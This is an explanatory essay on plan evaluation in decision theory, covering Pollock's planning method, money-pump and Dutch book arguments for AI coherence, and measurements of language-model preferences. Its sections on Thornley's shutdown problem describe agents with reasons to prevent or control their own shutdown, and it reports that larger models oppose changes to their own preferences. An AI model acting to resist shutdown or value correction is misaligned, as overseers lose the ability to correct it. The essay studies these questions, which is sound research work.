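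A presumption that is reliable for pairs of plans may also be unreliable for a whole master plan. Suppose that any two plans have a 1% chance of interacting, independently of other pairs. The chance that a new plan interacts with none of 299 existing plans is then only 0.99^299, or about 5%. For that chance to reach 95%, no more than about one pair in 5,800 could interact. The second assumption can therefore fail for nearly every new plan even if it holds for 99% of pairs. Many of these interactions may be too small to change a decision, but the agent needs the third assumption to find the ones that matter.

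A robot that finds only some of the interactions between its plans may still choose wrongly. With the charger next to office 2, adding the separate values gives 15 for P1+P3 and 13 for P2+P3, but the true values are 12 and 14. If the robot discovers only that recharging is harder after visiting office 1, it compares 12 with 13 and correctly chooses office 2. If it discovers only that recharging is easier after visiting office 2, it compares 15 with 14 and wrongly stays with office 1.

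Helpful interactions, such as the savings that Foulser et al. studied, are especially easy to miss. Suppose that a robot gains 2 from watering a plant beside its charger but loses 3 by making the trip. By itself the plan is worth −1, so an agent that keeps only local plans with positive expected values will discard it. But if the robot is going to the charger anyway, the plan adds 2. Pollock's procedure starts from plans that seem worthwhile by themselves, although he says that an agent should look for desirable interactions as well as harmful ones.

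The agent's attitude to risk matters too. As the example of the agent with square-root utility showed, even unrelated plans can interact through the utility function, so their expected utilities add up reliably only if utility is linear. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion can instead add the certainty equivalents of independent plans.

Pollock's assumption is more likely to hold where the world divides into fairly separate parts. *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (2013) uses Herbert Simon's idea that many complex systems consist of subsystems that interact only weakly. A planner can then work on each subsystem separately, but it must exchange information between them, because local plans that rest on contradictory assumptions are unlikely to succeed together. How well Pollock's method works therefore depends a great deal on the agent's environment and on whether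 the agent's plans divide along the same lines as that environment.

### Pricing a new option against existing plans

Horty and Pollack (2001) developed a closely related theory in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans*. They also evaluate an option by how it would combine with what the agent has already decided to do, and they allow the existing plans to be incomplete. Martha Pollack (2001) gives an example in *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* of someone who is going to the airport tomorrow but hasn't decided whether to take a taxi or a cheaper shuttle van. A colleague now suggests a lunchtime meeting.

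Suppose the van costs $20, the taxi costs $50 and the meeting is worth $25. If the meeting is at the office and will run too late for the van, accepting it means taking the taxi to the airport, which costs $30 more. The meeting would have been worthwhile on a free day, but it now leaves the agent $5 worse off. If the meeting is at an airport hotel instead, someone with no flight to catch would spend $40 on the van there and back, which is more than the meeting is worth. The agent is going to the airport anyway, so the meeting adds no travel cost and is worth the full $25.

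These are marginal values, and Pollock's formula gives the same answers. But Horty and Pollack's work concentrates on options whose benefit is already known, so the agent only has to work out the cost. Pollock also allows one plan to change the value of another's goal. To keep the calculation manageable, Pollack reports an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can give a usable answer whenever the agent interrupts it and a better one if it runs longer.

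The two theories differ more in how firmly the agent keeps to the plans it has already adopted. Horty and Pollack take their framework from Bratman, for whom adopting a plan is a commitment. *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) lists managing commitments and assessing alternatives as separate tasks. For Pollock, the agent has enough reason to abandon part of its master plan whenever the change would raise the plan's value.

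Bratman and colleagues explain how commitments save effort. An agent's existing plans give it definite problems to solve, such as how to get to a meeting. They also filter its options, because the agent normally doesn't weigh up new options that conflict with them. A second mechanism, the filter override, picks out problems and opportunities important enough to justify reconsidering a plan. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps reconsidering and loses the benefit of having plans, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses important changes.

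A robot of this kind might adopt P1+P3 and then ignore the suggestion to go to office 2 instead. It would get 12, while a robot that followed Pollock's rule and considered the change would get 14. But if considering the change used time or battery charge worth more than 2, ignoring the suggestion would have been better.

Roy's *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* gives a mathematical version of the filter. An agent that intends to obtain one of certain prizes discards every option whose probability of yielding one is below a chosen threshold, then picks the option it prefers from the rest. A threshold of 0 discards nothing, and a threshold of 1 leaves only options that are certain to succeed. Discarding options may remove some of the mixtures that the continuity axiom requires, so the usual proof that the agent maximises expected utility doesn't carry over to the shorter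 list. Roy recovers it only for a special class of preferences.

### Satisficing and salient options

Pollock's approach resembles what Simon called satisficing, in which an agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. Pollock points out two differences. A satisficer rejects a plan below its threshold, even if the plan is better than nothing, and it keeps an acceptable plan even when it discovers a better one. With a threshold of 11, a satisficing robot would reject P1, worth 10, then accept P1+P3, worth 12, and ignore P2+P3, worth 14. Under Pollock's rule, the robot would adopt each of the three in turn.

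The contrast is less sharp when the robot has to decide how long to keep looking. In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock describes the aim as finding good master plans and improving them as better ones come along. But searching takes time, and the rule for changes doesn't determine when another search is worthwhile. A deadline or a judgement that the present plan is good enough has to end the search.

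Weirich proposes a different way to keep the task manageable: optimising among salient options, roughly those that stand out as worth considering. He argues that this has the virtues of locally global planning without certain drawbacks. He still thinks decision theory should adopt some of Pollock's ideas about settling for improvements when an agent can't realistically compare all its options.

The two proposals are more similar than they look. An agent that follows Pollock's loop always holds the best master plan it has evaluated so far. It starts with the empty plan, the only one it has evaluated, and switches to a new candidate only if that candidate is better than its current plan. So when the agent acts, it has in effect optimised among the master plans it has considered.

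Pollock's rule and Weirich's proposal can give different verdicts when the agent overlooks an option it should have considered. Suppose the robot adopts P1 and then P3, and sets off without considering office 2, although the charger is plainly visible next to it. Every change it made satisfied Pollock's rule. On Weirich's proposal, the robot has chosen badly if office 2 was a salient option. Weirich's verdict seems better, but it depends on an account of which options are salient. Listing every salient combination of 300 plans could also be as hard as the search Pollock wanted to avoid. If so, the agent would have to build its list gradually, much as Pollock recommends.

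### Morton's doubts

An agent with limited time can put more effort into evaluating particular actions or into evaluating the larger plans that guide them. As a compromise, Pollock's agent calculates in detail how a small plan fits into the whole, but keeps its broad plan of life as long as it seems to be working well enough. Morton describes this as an elaborate form of optimising wrapped in something like satisficing, and questions whether Pollock has shown that the compromise is a good one. Morton suspects that there may be no best compromise, and notes that a combination of efficient procedures need not be efficient as a whole.

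Pollock can reply that he argues at each stage that the work is manageable, and Morton acknowledges that he does. The assumption that values add up is meant to ensure that small plans usually combine well. But Morton expects many exceptions, and asks whether they would lead to more bad results than some other compromise would. Pollock doesn't answer this when he argues for the assumption, because he doesn't compare his method with any other. The answer probably depends on how strongly an agent's plans interact.

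Morton also points out that people make mistakes, and that a method that saves calculation may be harder to follow correctly. Software is less likely to make mistakes in following a method, but its estimates of expected value can still be wrong, and such errors undermine the proof that the robot never returns to a master plan it has abandoned. If the robot overestimates P1+P3 one time and P2+P3 the next, it may switch back and forth between them.

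The robot can prevent this by requiring a larger gain before it changes anything. If none of its estimates is wrong by more than e, and it switches only when the estimated gain is more than 2e, the true gain must be positive and the proof holds again. It will miss some small improvements, but it will accept any change it considers if the true gain is more than 4e. With errors of up to 0.4, for example, it would need an estimated gain of more than 0.8, and it would always accept the move from 12 to 14. A robot that follows Pollock's rule therefore has a reason to hold on to its plans, somewhat as Bratman recommends.

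## What coherence arguments require of preferences over plans

A robot that keeps switching between two plans wastes at least the effort of walking back each time. A well-known argument starts from this kind of waste and concludes that a capable enough AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser. If the argument is sound, it might seem to rule out an agent whose preference between two plans reverses when it adds a third plan to both.

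### From avoiding waste to maximising expected utility

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and will pay a penny for any swap she likes. She pays to exchange the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, and now has the same apple and three pennies fewer. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts at every step and that leaves it with what it started with, minus a payment.

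A choice is dominated if another available choice would have left the agent better off whatever happened. With this term, the argument about AI runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences break one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will make dominated choices in some situations.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid dominated choices, because their designers, their training or the systems themselves will remove the tendency to make them.
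3. An agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. So advanced AI systems will choose as if they were maximising expected utility.

AI Impacts draws the weaker conclusion that there will be some pressure towards coherence. For the prospect of loss to change a system from within, the system must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences and alter them. The likely loss must also be large enough to matter, and the system must treat it as a reason to change. This last condition is not trivial, because the woman with the apple liked each of her swaps and so could conclude that losing three pennies was a good thing.

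### What the preferences are about

The axioms apply to preferences between lotteries over outcomes, so the argument depends on what counts as an outcome. For an agent with plans, an outcome might be a subplan, a whole plan or a trajectory.

An outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent, and a subplan usually doesn't. Suppose the robot can take the copy to office 1 (P1) or to office 2 (P2), and the only charger is next to office 2. The robot chooses P1 if it isn't going to recharge and P2 if it is. An observer who recorded only the destination would see the robot prefer each office to the other and might suspect a money pump, because the record leaves out the battery, which the robot cares about.

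The second premise also concerns whole plans, because a choice is dominated only if it leaves the agent worse off overall. The effort of recharging lowers the robot's utility by 3, but this isn't a waste if a charged battery raises it by 8.

If the outcomes are whole plans, the robot can satisfy every axiom and still prefer office 1 by itself but office 2 with recharging (P3), because the axioms don't restrict how merged plans affect one another. So even if the argument succeeds completely, it shows only that the robot will have a utility function over whole plans. That function may reverse the order of the offices any number of times, depending on what else the plan includes.

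### Pumping a robot that swaps parts

No trader can money-pump a robot that always compares whole plans. Each trade it accepts must raise the value of its whole plan minus the total it has paid, so it can't return to the same plan with less money. The same reasoning showed why the robot never returns to a master plan it has abandoned.

But suppose the robot uses two methods. It compares stand-alone values when a trader offers to swap one subplan for another, and totals when a trader offers to swap the whole plan. It starts with P2+P3, and each trade costs 0.5.

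| Offer | How the robot assesses it | Plan after the trade | Value of the plan | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | P2+P3 | 14 | 0 |
| Replace P2 with P1 | 10 is more than 8, a gain of 2 | P1+P3 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Replace P1+P3 with P2+P3 | 14 is more than 12, a gain of 2 | P2+P3 | 14 | 1 |

The robot is back where it started and has lost 1. It will lose another 1 each time the trader repeats the offers. A robot that compared whole plans at every step would have refused the first trade, because it would have had to pay 0.5 to swap a plan worth 14 for one worth 12.

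The trader could have charged almost 2 for each trade, or almost 4 a round. The limit of 4 is the difference between the two interactions, I(P2, P3) − I(P1, P3) = 1 − (−3) = 4. The robot overvalues the swap by this amount because P1's advantage over P2 is smaller when the robot is also recharging, and the interactions account for the whole reduction.

The robot can lose money even when its preference between the offices doesn't reverse. Suppose P1+P3 were worth 14.5, so that office 1 stayed ahead by only 0.5. The trader could charge 1.9 to replace P2 with P1, a swap the robot values at 2. The trader could then pay the robot 0.6 to exchange P1+P3 for P2+P3, and the robot would accept because it loses only 0.5 in value. The robot would be back at P2+P3 with 1.3 less money. Separability keeps the offices in the same order, but an agent that trades parts at their stand-alone values also needs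 the *size* of the gap to stay the same. The robot is safe from such losses only if recharging changes the value of both deliveries by the same amount.

One-sided merging doesn't expose the robot to a money pump. In the original office, a robot with P1 might pay to move to P2+P3 and then pay again to move to P1+P3. But each step is a real improvement, and nobody could get the robot back to P1 without compensating it for the lost recharging.

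The two-method robot can lose out even without an actual trader. Suppose one part of its software picks destinations by their stand-alone values, while another periodically reviews the whole plan. The first sends the robot towards office 1, the second turns it back, and each change of direction uses battery charge. Pollock's marginal expected value avoids this problem, since replacing P2 with P1 is worth −2 relative to a master plan that already includes recharging.

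A coherence argument therefore requires this robot not to trade subplans at prices that ignore the rest of its plan. The robot doesn't have to keep a fixed preference for office 1 over office 2, and the robot that tried to keep one lost money.

### The package principle

Another family of coherence arguments, called Dutch book arguments, concerns beliefs. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the charger works and also a 60% chance that it doesn't. It will pay 6 for a bet that pays 10 if the charger works, and another 6 for one that pays 10 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the robot spends 12 to receive 10. The conclusion is that the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 100%.

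The argument establishes a sure loss only if we assume that a robot willing to pay 6 for each bet will pay 12 for the pair. Philosophers call this assumption the package principle, according to which the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of the separate bets.

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent need not accept this. Once the robot holds the first bet, which it values at 6, it can see that buying the second would guarantee it exactly 10. The second bet is then worth only 4 to it, so it refuses to pay 6 and avoids the guaranteed loss, even though its odd beliefs haven't changed. Schick made a similar point about money pumps. The woman with the apple may like each swap by itself and still refuse the third because she can see where the series leads.

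A defender of the Dutch book argument can reply that the robot's separate prices show it is confused, whether or not anyone exploits it. The two bets together guarantee a payout of 10, yet the robot would pay 12 for them if it assessed them one at a time. But this reply treats the sum of the two separate prices as the robot's price for the pair, which Schick disputes.

The principle is reasonable for small bets, where what an agent wins on one hardly affects the usefulness of what it wins on another, but much less reasonable for plans. Suppose the robot has to buy permission for each errand, and the prices are 9.5 for delivering to office 1 and 4.5 for recharging. Taken separately, the errands are worth 10 and 5, so a robot that follows the package principle buys both. It pays 14 for a combination worth 12 and would have done better to stay where it was. A robot that uses marginal values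 buys only the delivery, because recharging would then add only 2.

Plans that are worth more together than separately lead to the opposite mistake. A robot that already has permission for P2 and P3 might sell those permissions separately for 8.2 and 5.2. Each sale looks profitable, but the robot has given up a combination worth 14 for a total of 13.4.

The usual lesson of the Dutch book doesn't apply to plans that interact. Here an agent that follows the package principle, valuing a combination of plans at the sum of their separate values, suffers a sure loss, while an agent that violates the principle does not. An argument that agents must value plans additively can't assume the principle, because additivity is in dispute.

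### Whether coherence rules anything out

If subplans are too small to count as outcomes, one response is to describe outcomes as fully as possible, as trajectories. But this risks making the coherence argument empty. AI Impacts reports Rohin Shah's version of this objection, which is that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks the resulting history above every other, so any behaviour is consistent with coherence.

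The robot that lost 1 a round is maximising utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the trajectory in which it goes back and forth and pays each time, and 0 to every other trajectory. The payments are then part of what it prefers. The same construction works in an uncertain world for any policy that never randomises. If every trajectory in which the robot always does what the policy prescribes has a utility of 1, and the rest have 0, the policy has an expected utility of 1, and no other policy can have more.

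Richard Ngo has raised a related difficulty. Coherence restricts an agent's behaviour if its preferences are only about momentary states of the world, but there is little reason to expect capable agents to care only about those. If the preferences are about trajectories, coherence rules out nothing. The office robot's sensible behaviour looks inconsistent if it is assumed to rank only destinations, but if it is assumed to rank whole trajectories, even senseless behaviour looks consistent.

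One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If there is independent evidence that the robot cares only about deliveries, battery charge, effort and money, then going back and forth is a loss by its own standards. The coherence argument then rules out some behaviour again, but partly by assuming what the robot's goals are. The restriction doesn't have to make plans separable, since effort can still depend on the whole route.

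Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, replies to Shah by asking what an incoherent agent is likely to become. If an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls becomes coherent, she expects it to settle on a price such as twelve, rather than come to value one exact sequence of purchases or start wanting to ride a dolphin. On this view, such strange utility functions are possible but unlikely. The coherent agent would have nearly the same goals as before and work against itself less often, so it should usually pursue them more forcefully.

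Grace's reply is plausible for the robot. If it notices that it is walking back and forth, the easiest change is to check its battery plans before comparing offices. But this supports a prediction about agents that begin with ordinary goals, and that prediction doesn't follow from the axioms. AI Impacts also allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

The robot also needs only a small reform. It has to compare deliveries and recharging together, but it doesn't need a utility function that covers everything it might ever do. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* raises a broader doubt, suggesting that trained systems, like animals, are more likely to have context-dependent values than a single fixed utility function, though its author labels this as low-confidence speculation. One commenter on the post proposes that agents may remove the conflicts they notice without ever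 becoming utility maximisers overall. Another replies that such agents could still build systems that are utility maximisers.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

The completeness axiom requires an agent to rank any two options against each other, but some philosophers deny that an agent has to satisfy it to avoid dominated choices.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley defines preference by choice: an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, it lacks a preference, either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. An indifferent agent will prefer whichever option is improved, however slightly. For example, someone who is indifferent between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, will prefer the one to which a fourth is added. An agent with a preferential gap may still have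 no preference after a small improvement. Many people have such a gap between some career as an accountant and some career as a clown, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't make them prefer either one.

Thornley is interested in gaps because they might make AI agents easier to shut down. Suppose an agent prefers a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to a long one in which it makes $1. If its preferences are complete, it must have a preference between a short trajectory and at least one of the long ones. If it is indifferent between the short trajectory and the $1 trajectory, for example, it must prefer the $2 trajectory to the short one. It would then sometimes have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have gaps between all trajectories of different lengths.

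If coherence required completeness, this proposal would produce agents that waste resources. For example, suppose a rover prefers a sharp image to a blurred one, but has a preferential gap between a rock sample and either image. It might trade the sharp image for the sample, then the sample for the blurred image, and end up worse off than it started.

Thornley denies that an agent with gaps must fall into this trap. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the sharp image, the rover may keep the sample or go back, but it may not take the blurred image. It never needs to decide whether the sample is better than an image. The rule makes the rover's choice depend on its past, so it in effect evaluates a sequence of exchanges and not just the item on offer. The philosopher Adam Bales also denies that an agent has to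 maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation.

Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps could nevertheless do better by filling them in. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and accept a different one only if both prefer it. Their utilities for the three toppings that matter are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
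| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they have gaps between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract that the friends sign before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto with some probability, and David gives up his with some probability. They choose these probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less. If 10% of cases shift from mushroom to pepperoni, each friend's expected utility rises by 0.1.

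The same procedure applies to a single agent whose preferences have this structure. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that only preferences equivalent to a utility function are stable once commitments are possible. They acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider each pizza, and if the two expect different offers, there may be no contract that both would sign. If a pizza's trading value changes over time, they may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking of toppings.

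Jeremy Gillen has applied a similar argument to Thornley's agents. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of good luck and a 10% chance of bad luck, and shuts itself down half the time in either case. It is then lucky and running 45% of the time, unlucky and running 5%, and shut down 50%. If it instead commits to shutting down whenever it is unlucky and in four-ninths of the lucky cases, it is still shut down 50% of the time, but it is lucky whenever it runs. The agent therefore has a reason to control when shutdown happens, even though it has no preference between running and shutting down.

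These arguments make it doubtful that gaps in preferences will survive in an agent that can plan ahead and commit to its future choices. They are weaker for an agent that can't commit to those choices or assigns no probabilities to them. They also concern gaps between whole outcomes, and don't give the agent a reason to complete its preferences over subplans.

Preferential gaps are often the right attitude toward subplans. Suppose the robot hasn't decided whether to recharge. Office 1 is better by 2 if it doesn't recharge and worse by 2 if it does, so the robot has no settled preference between the offices. Adding 0.5 to the value of going to office 1 makes it better by 2.5 without recharging and worse by 1.5 with it, so the robot still has no settled preference. By Thornley's definition, that could be a preferential gap. The gap does no harm as long as the robot decides whether to recharge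 before it pays for a delivery. If the robot instead always preferred office 1, it would be vulnerable to the part-swapping pump.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Most of this debate took place without evidence about actual AI systems' preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure these preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer.

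Asking about every pair would have taken 124,750 comparisons for each model, so the researchers chose the pairs they expected to be most informative. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

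P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Preferences count as coherent to the extent that these numbers predict comparisons that the researchers left out when fitting them. This partly answers the triviality objection, since a utility function invented to match past behaviour wouldn't predict new answers.

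The predictions became more accurate as models became larger. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if a model chose at random in each pair. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

They also tested whether the utility of a lottery matched the expected utility of its outcomes. The average error fell as models grew, both when the researchers stated the probabilities and when the model had to infer them, as with the result of an election. This test covers lotteries over outcomes, not combinations of them, so a model could pass it perfectly and still value two outcomes together at far more or less than the sum of their separate utilities.

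Another experiment came closer to testing preferences over plans. It used 20 situations, each with two possible starting states and two possible endings. For example, one starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states more closely matched the values of the endings they were likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. So the models seem to value some states for their consequences, as an agent must to evaluate plans. But each situation contained only one process, so there was no second process to merge it with.

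For amounts of a single good, such as the number of lives saved in a country, a logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities well. This implies a prediction that the researchers didn't test. Suppose a model's utility for saving N people is ln N, and it uses the same function for risky choices. It will prefer saving 35 people for certain, with a utility of 3.56, to an even chance of saving 10 or 100, with an expected utility of 3.45. Now add an unrelated plan that saves another 100 people in either case. If the model adds up the lives, the certain option has a utility of 4.91 and the gamble has 5.00, so it now prefers the gamble. The agent with square-root utility reversed its preference in the same way.

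How models choose between sooner and later payments bears on whether they would follow through on their plans. The researchers offered a choice between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely, and the fit of such curves improved with scale. A hyperbolic discounter may change its mind as time passes. For example, if it divides an amount by 1 + 0.1t when the delay is t months, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at $937.50. But if both payments are 24 months further away, it values them at about $294 and $375, and prefers to wait for the larger one. Once the 24 months have passed, it will switch to preferring the $1,000. The experiment measured only delays from the present, so it doesn't establish that a model would reverse its choice in this way.

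Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to evaluate futures in which the models' own preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to such changes, especially where the original preference was strong. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values. The finding also concerns a change in the utility function itself, whereas the robot's reversal between offices leaves its utility function unchanged.

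### How much depends on the question

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This estimate came from questions about how many people from each country were saved from a terminal illness, but the questions didn't specify what happened to the people in the other option. A model could interpret them as being about which of two pieces of news it would rather hear, and its answer may depend on what the news implies about the rest of the world.

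The same ambiguity affected P1, which could mean delivering without recharging or delivering with the battery question still open. An informal rerun of the test on GPT-4o, posted online, removed some of the ambiguity by having each option also state who would die. The model still ranked the two countries in the same order, but the ratio of American to Japanese lives fell from about 6 to 1 under the original wording to 1.7 to 1. An agent that adds up the values of its plans needs stable ratios as well as a stable order.

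Answering questions also differs from carrying out plans. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This shows some agreement between the open-ended answers and the answers used to measure utility, but neither had real consequences.

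*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from states of the world to a model's own conversations. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), the researchers gave each of 56 models pairs of transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part, and asked which experience had made it happier. Utilities again fitted the answers reasonably well, and better in larger models. In 12 open-weight models, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity predicted its choices with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as the utilities did (84.6%).

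The researchers also had models rate single conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the pairwise utilities was 0.47. An agent with one stable scale for its experiences should give similar results under both methods, so this correlation suggests a shared but quite noisy scale. Williams argues that such evidence doesn't distinguish something like pleasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Coherence arguments are about preferences, so they depend less on whether pleasure is involved. Role-play is a bigger concern, because a model that plays a different character in its next task may have different preferences.

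Ren and colleagues also report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Pairwise comparisons alone can't determine one, since adding the same number to every utility leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A zero point would help evaluate combinations, because a plan with a positive value should normally be worth adding to others. But it wouldn't show that two experiences stay in the same order whatever the model combines them with.

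### Tests of combined outcomes

The main experiments in *Utility Engineering* never combined two of the 500 outcomes into one. Combining every pair would produce 124,750 new outcomes, and the original 500 utilities don't determine the value of any of them. The low rate of cycles doesn't determine these values either, because a ranking without cycles is compatible with any amount of interaction between the outcomes in a pair.

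Some later work, such as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), uses outcomes with several parts. Models play games that affect their own earnings, another player's earnings and the environment. The researchers assume a formula for how a model values these parts, including the gap between the two players' earnings, and estimate its weights separately for each game. If the formula is right, the weights can show what a model cares about. But the formula largely fixes in advance whether a model's preference about one part depends on the others, which a test of separability would have to leave open.

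*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out axioms for the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. Under one of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a model that picks office 1 twice as often as office 2 should still do so when office 3 is added to the menu. The model still picks only one office from the larger menu, whereas in two-sided merging it would get the additional plan whichever office it picked. A model could therefore satisfy this axiom and still reverse its preference between offices 1 and 2 when it also had to recharge.

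No published study seems to have tested directly whether a language model keeps its preference between two plans when the same third plan is added to both. The charger example could test this. Researchers could ask a model to choose between the offices with and without recharging, and a reversal would be correct if the model knew where the charger was. They could then tell the model that it was already going to office 2 and recharging, and offer it office 1 instead for a small fee. The model would be incoherent in the same way as the part-swapping robot if it paid and then paid again to get its original plan back, but not if it reversed its preference between the offices and refused the first trade.

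## Taking whole policies as the objects of preference

A robot that compares whole plans is safe from the trader who exploited the part-swapping robot. But the "whole plans" in the office example covered only a delivery and a battery, and the robot could still have added the post or the plants. A universal plan covers every situation, so nothing can be added to it. Pollock considers universal plans as a way to escape his own argument about merging, but eventually rejects them.

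Any two universal plans prescribe different actions in at least one situation, so an agent can't carry out both. They all compete strongly. They also have the same scope, so no errand is left that could be merged with one plan but not another. The agent can therefore rank them by expected value.

### From policies to subplans

The agent still needs to know which office to visit. One method is to give each subplan P a value, V(P), equal to the value of the best universal plan that contains P. Suppose delivery and recharging are the only questions the office robot will ever face, so that the combinations in the earlier tables are its universal plans.

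| Subplan | V in the original office | V with the only charger next to office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 (office 1) | 15 | 12 |
| P2 (office 2) | 13 | 14 |
| P2+P3 (office 2 and recharge) | 13 | 14 |

Enlarging a subplan can never raise its V, because every universal plan that contains the larger subplan also contains the smaller one. In the original office, V(P2+P3) therefore can't exceed V(P2), which is below V(P1), so the robot may adopt P1, as common sense suggests.

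Two-sided merging can still reverse the order. With the charger next to office 2, the robot prefers office 2 overall, but if it has decided not to recharge, it prefers office 1, by 10 to 8. Office 2 and recharging both belong to the best policy here, so P2+P3 is worth as much as that policy, and no alternative to P2 can be worth more once the robot adds recharging to both. Office 1 can become the better choice only if the robot adds something to both plans that the best policy leaves out, such as not recharging.

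V measures what a subplan could lead to if the agent does everything else as well as possible. Office 1 is worth 12 if the robot goes on to recharge, but only 10 if it is going to forget to. The method therefore suits an agent that will follow its policy to the end.

### When there is a best policy

Even if nobody can enlarge a universal plan, there may always be a better one. Suppose the robot can collect a single payment on a day of its choice, and the payment on day n is 10 − 10/n. "Collect on day 8" and "collect on day 9" are both complete plans, and neither contains the other. Collecting a day later always pays more, but a robot that waits forever gets nothing.

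This can't happen with finitely many policies, which is why the forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* assumes a finite set of possible actions. The number can still be large. For example, a robot with 24 states and five actions has 5^24, or about 6 × 10^16, policies that assign one fixed action to each state.

An agent with no final day can still have a best policy if it discounts the future. If each day of waiting takes 2% off the value of the payment, the robot should collect on the eighth day, when the payment is worth about 7.44 to it. This kind of discounting guarantees a best policy whenever there are finitely many actions at each step and a limit on how much any step can be worth.

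### The number of situations

Pollock's main objection is that universal plans are too big. An agent that recognises 300 properties, each either present or absent, can be in 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains 10^78 elementary particles. By comparison, if an agent has adopted 30 plans of ten steps each, its master plan contains only 300 instructions. According to Pollock, the statistician Leonard Savage also considered making universal plans the objects of choice, but decided that the world was too complex.

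The puzzle of the 300 greasy blocks shows how quickly the numbers grow. As a formal planning problem, it has 599 steps, 300 for pressing buttons and 299 for looking at the table. Each block is greasy or clean, and on the table or off it, so there are 2^600 states, or about 10^180. The player can't see the grease, so a policy must specify an action for each set of probabilities the player might assign. Pollock puts the number of such sets at about 10^744. That seems too high, because it assumes the player could press every button up to 300 times, when there are only 300 presses in total. But even a player who never looks can distribute the presses among the buttons in about 10^179 ways.

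None of the decision-theoretic planning programs Pollock surveyed could solve this puzzle, and most couldn't even represent it. People solve it at once because, according to Pollock, they only have to consider the situations their own plan might lead to.

As before, comparing the value of a first press with that of a repeated one is enough to prove that this plan is best, without listing the situations.

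So there are too many situations for an agent to write out its policy as a list, but that doesn't rule out its having one. The rule "Recharge if the battery is below 20%, otherwise carry on" covers all 10^90 situations but mentions only one property. Pollock accepts that general descriptions like this could cover large classes of situations, but thinks it preposterous that they would let a real agent find a universal plan for the real world.

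He is probably right about finding the *best* plan. With two possible actions in each situation, there are 2^(2^300) policies but fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions of up to a million bits. So almost all policies have no description that short, and the best one may not have one either unless the world is quite regular.

But the agent can avoid one-sided merging without finding the best policy, as long as every candidate is complete. Two short rules that each cover every situation have equal scope, and the agent can estimate their expected values by simulation. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of simulated runs and how widely the results vary, not on the number of possible situations. In the blocks puzzle, the winnings from the best plan have a standard deviation of about $860, so the average over 10,000 simulated games has a standard error of about $9. That is usually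 enough to distinguish the best plan from one that presses one button twice and leaves another untouched, which is worth $50.50 less.

*Why you must maximize expected utility* similarly defends the ideal. A perfect reasoner could write down what it would do in every conceivable situation, and would then make a single choice between giant lookup tables. The post compares this reasoner to a Carnot engine, a theoretically perfect heat engine that engineers can only approximate but can still learn from.

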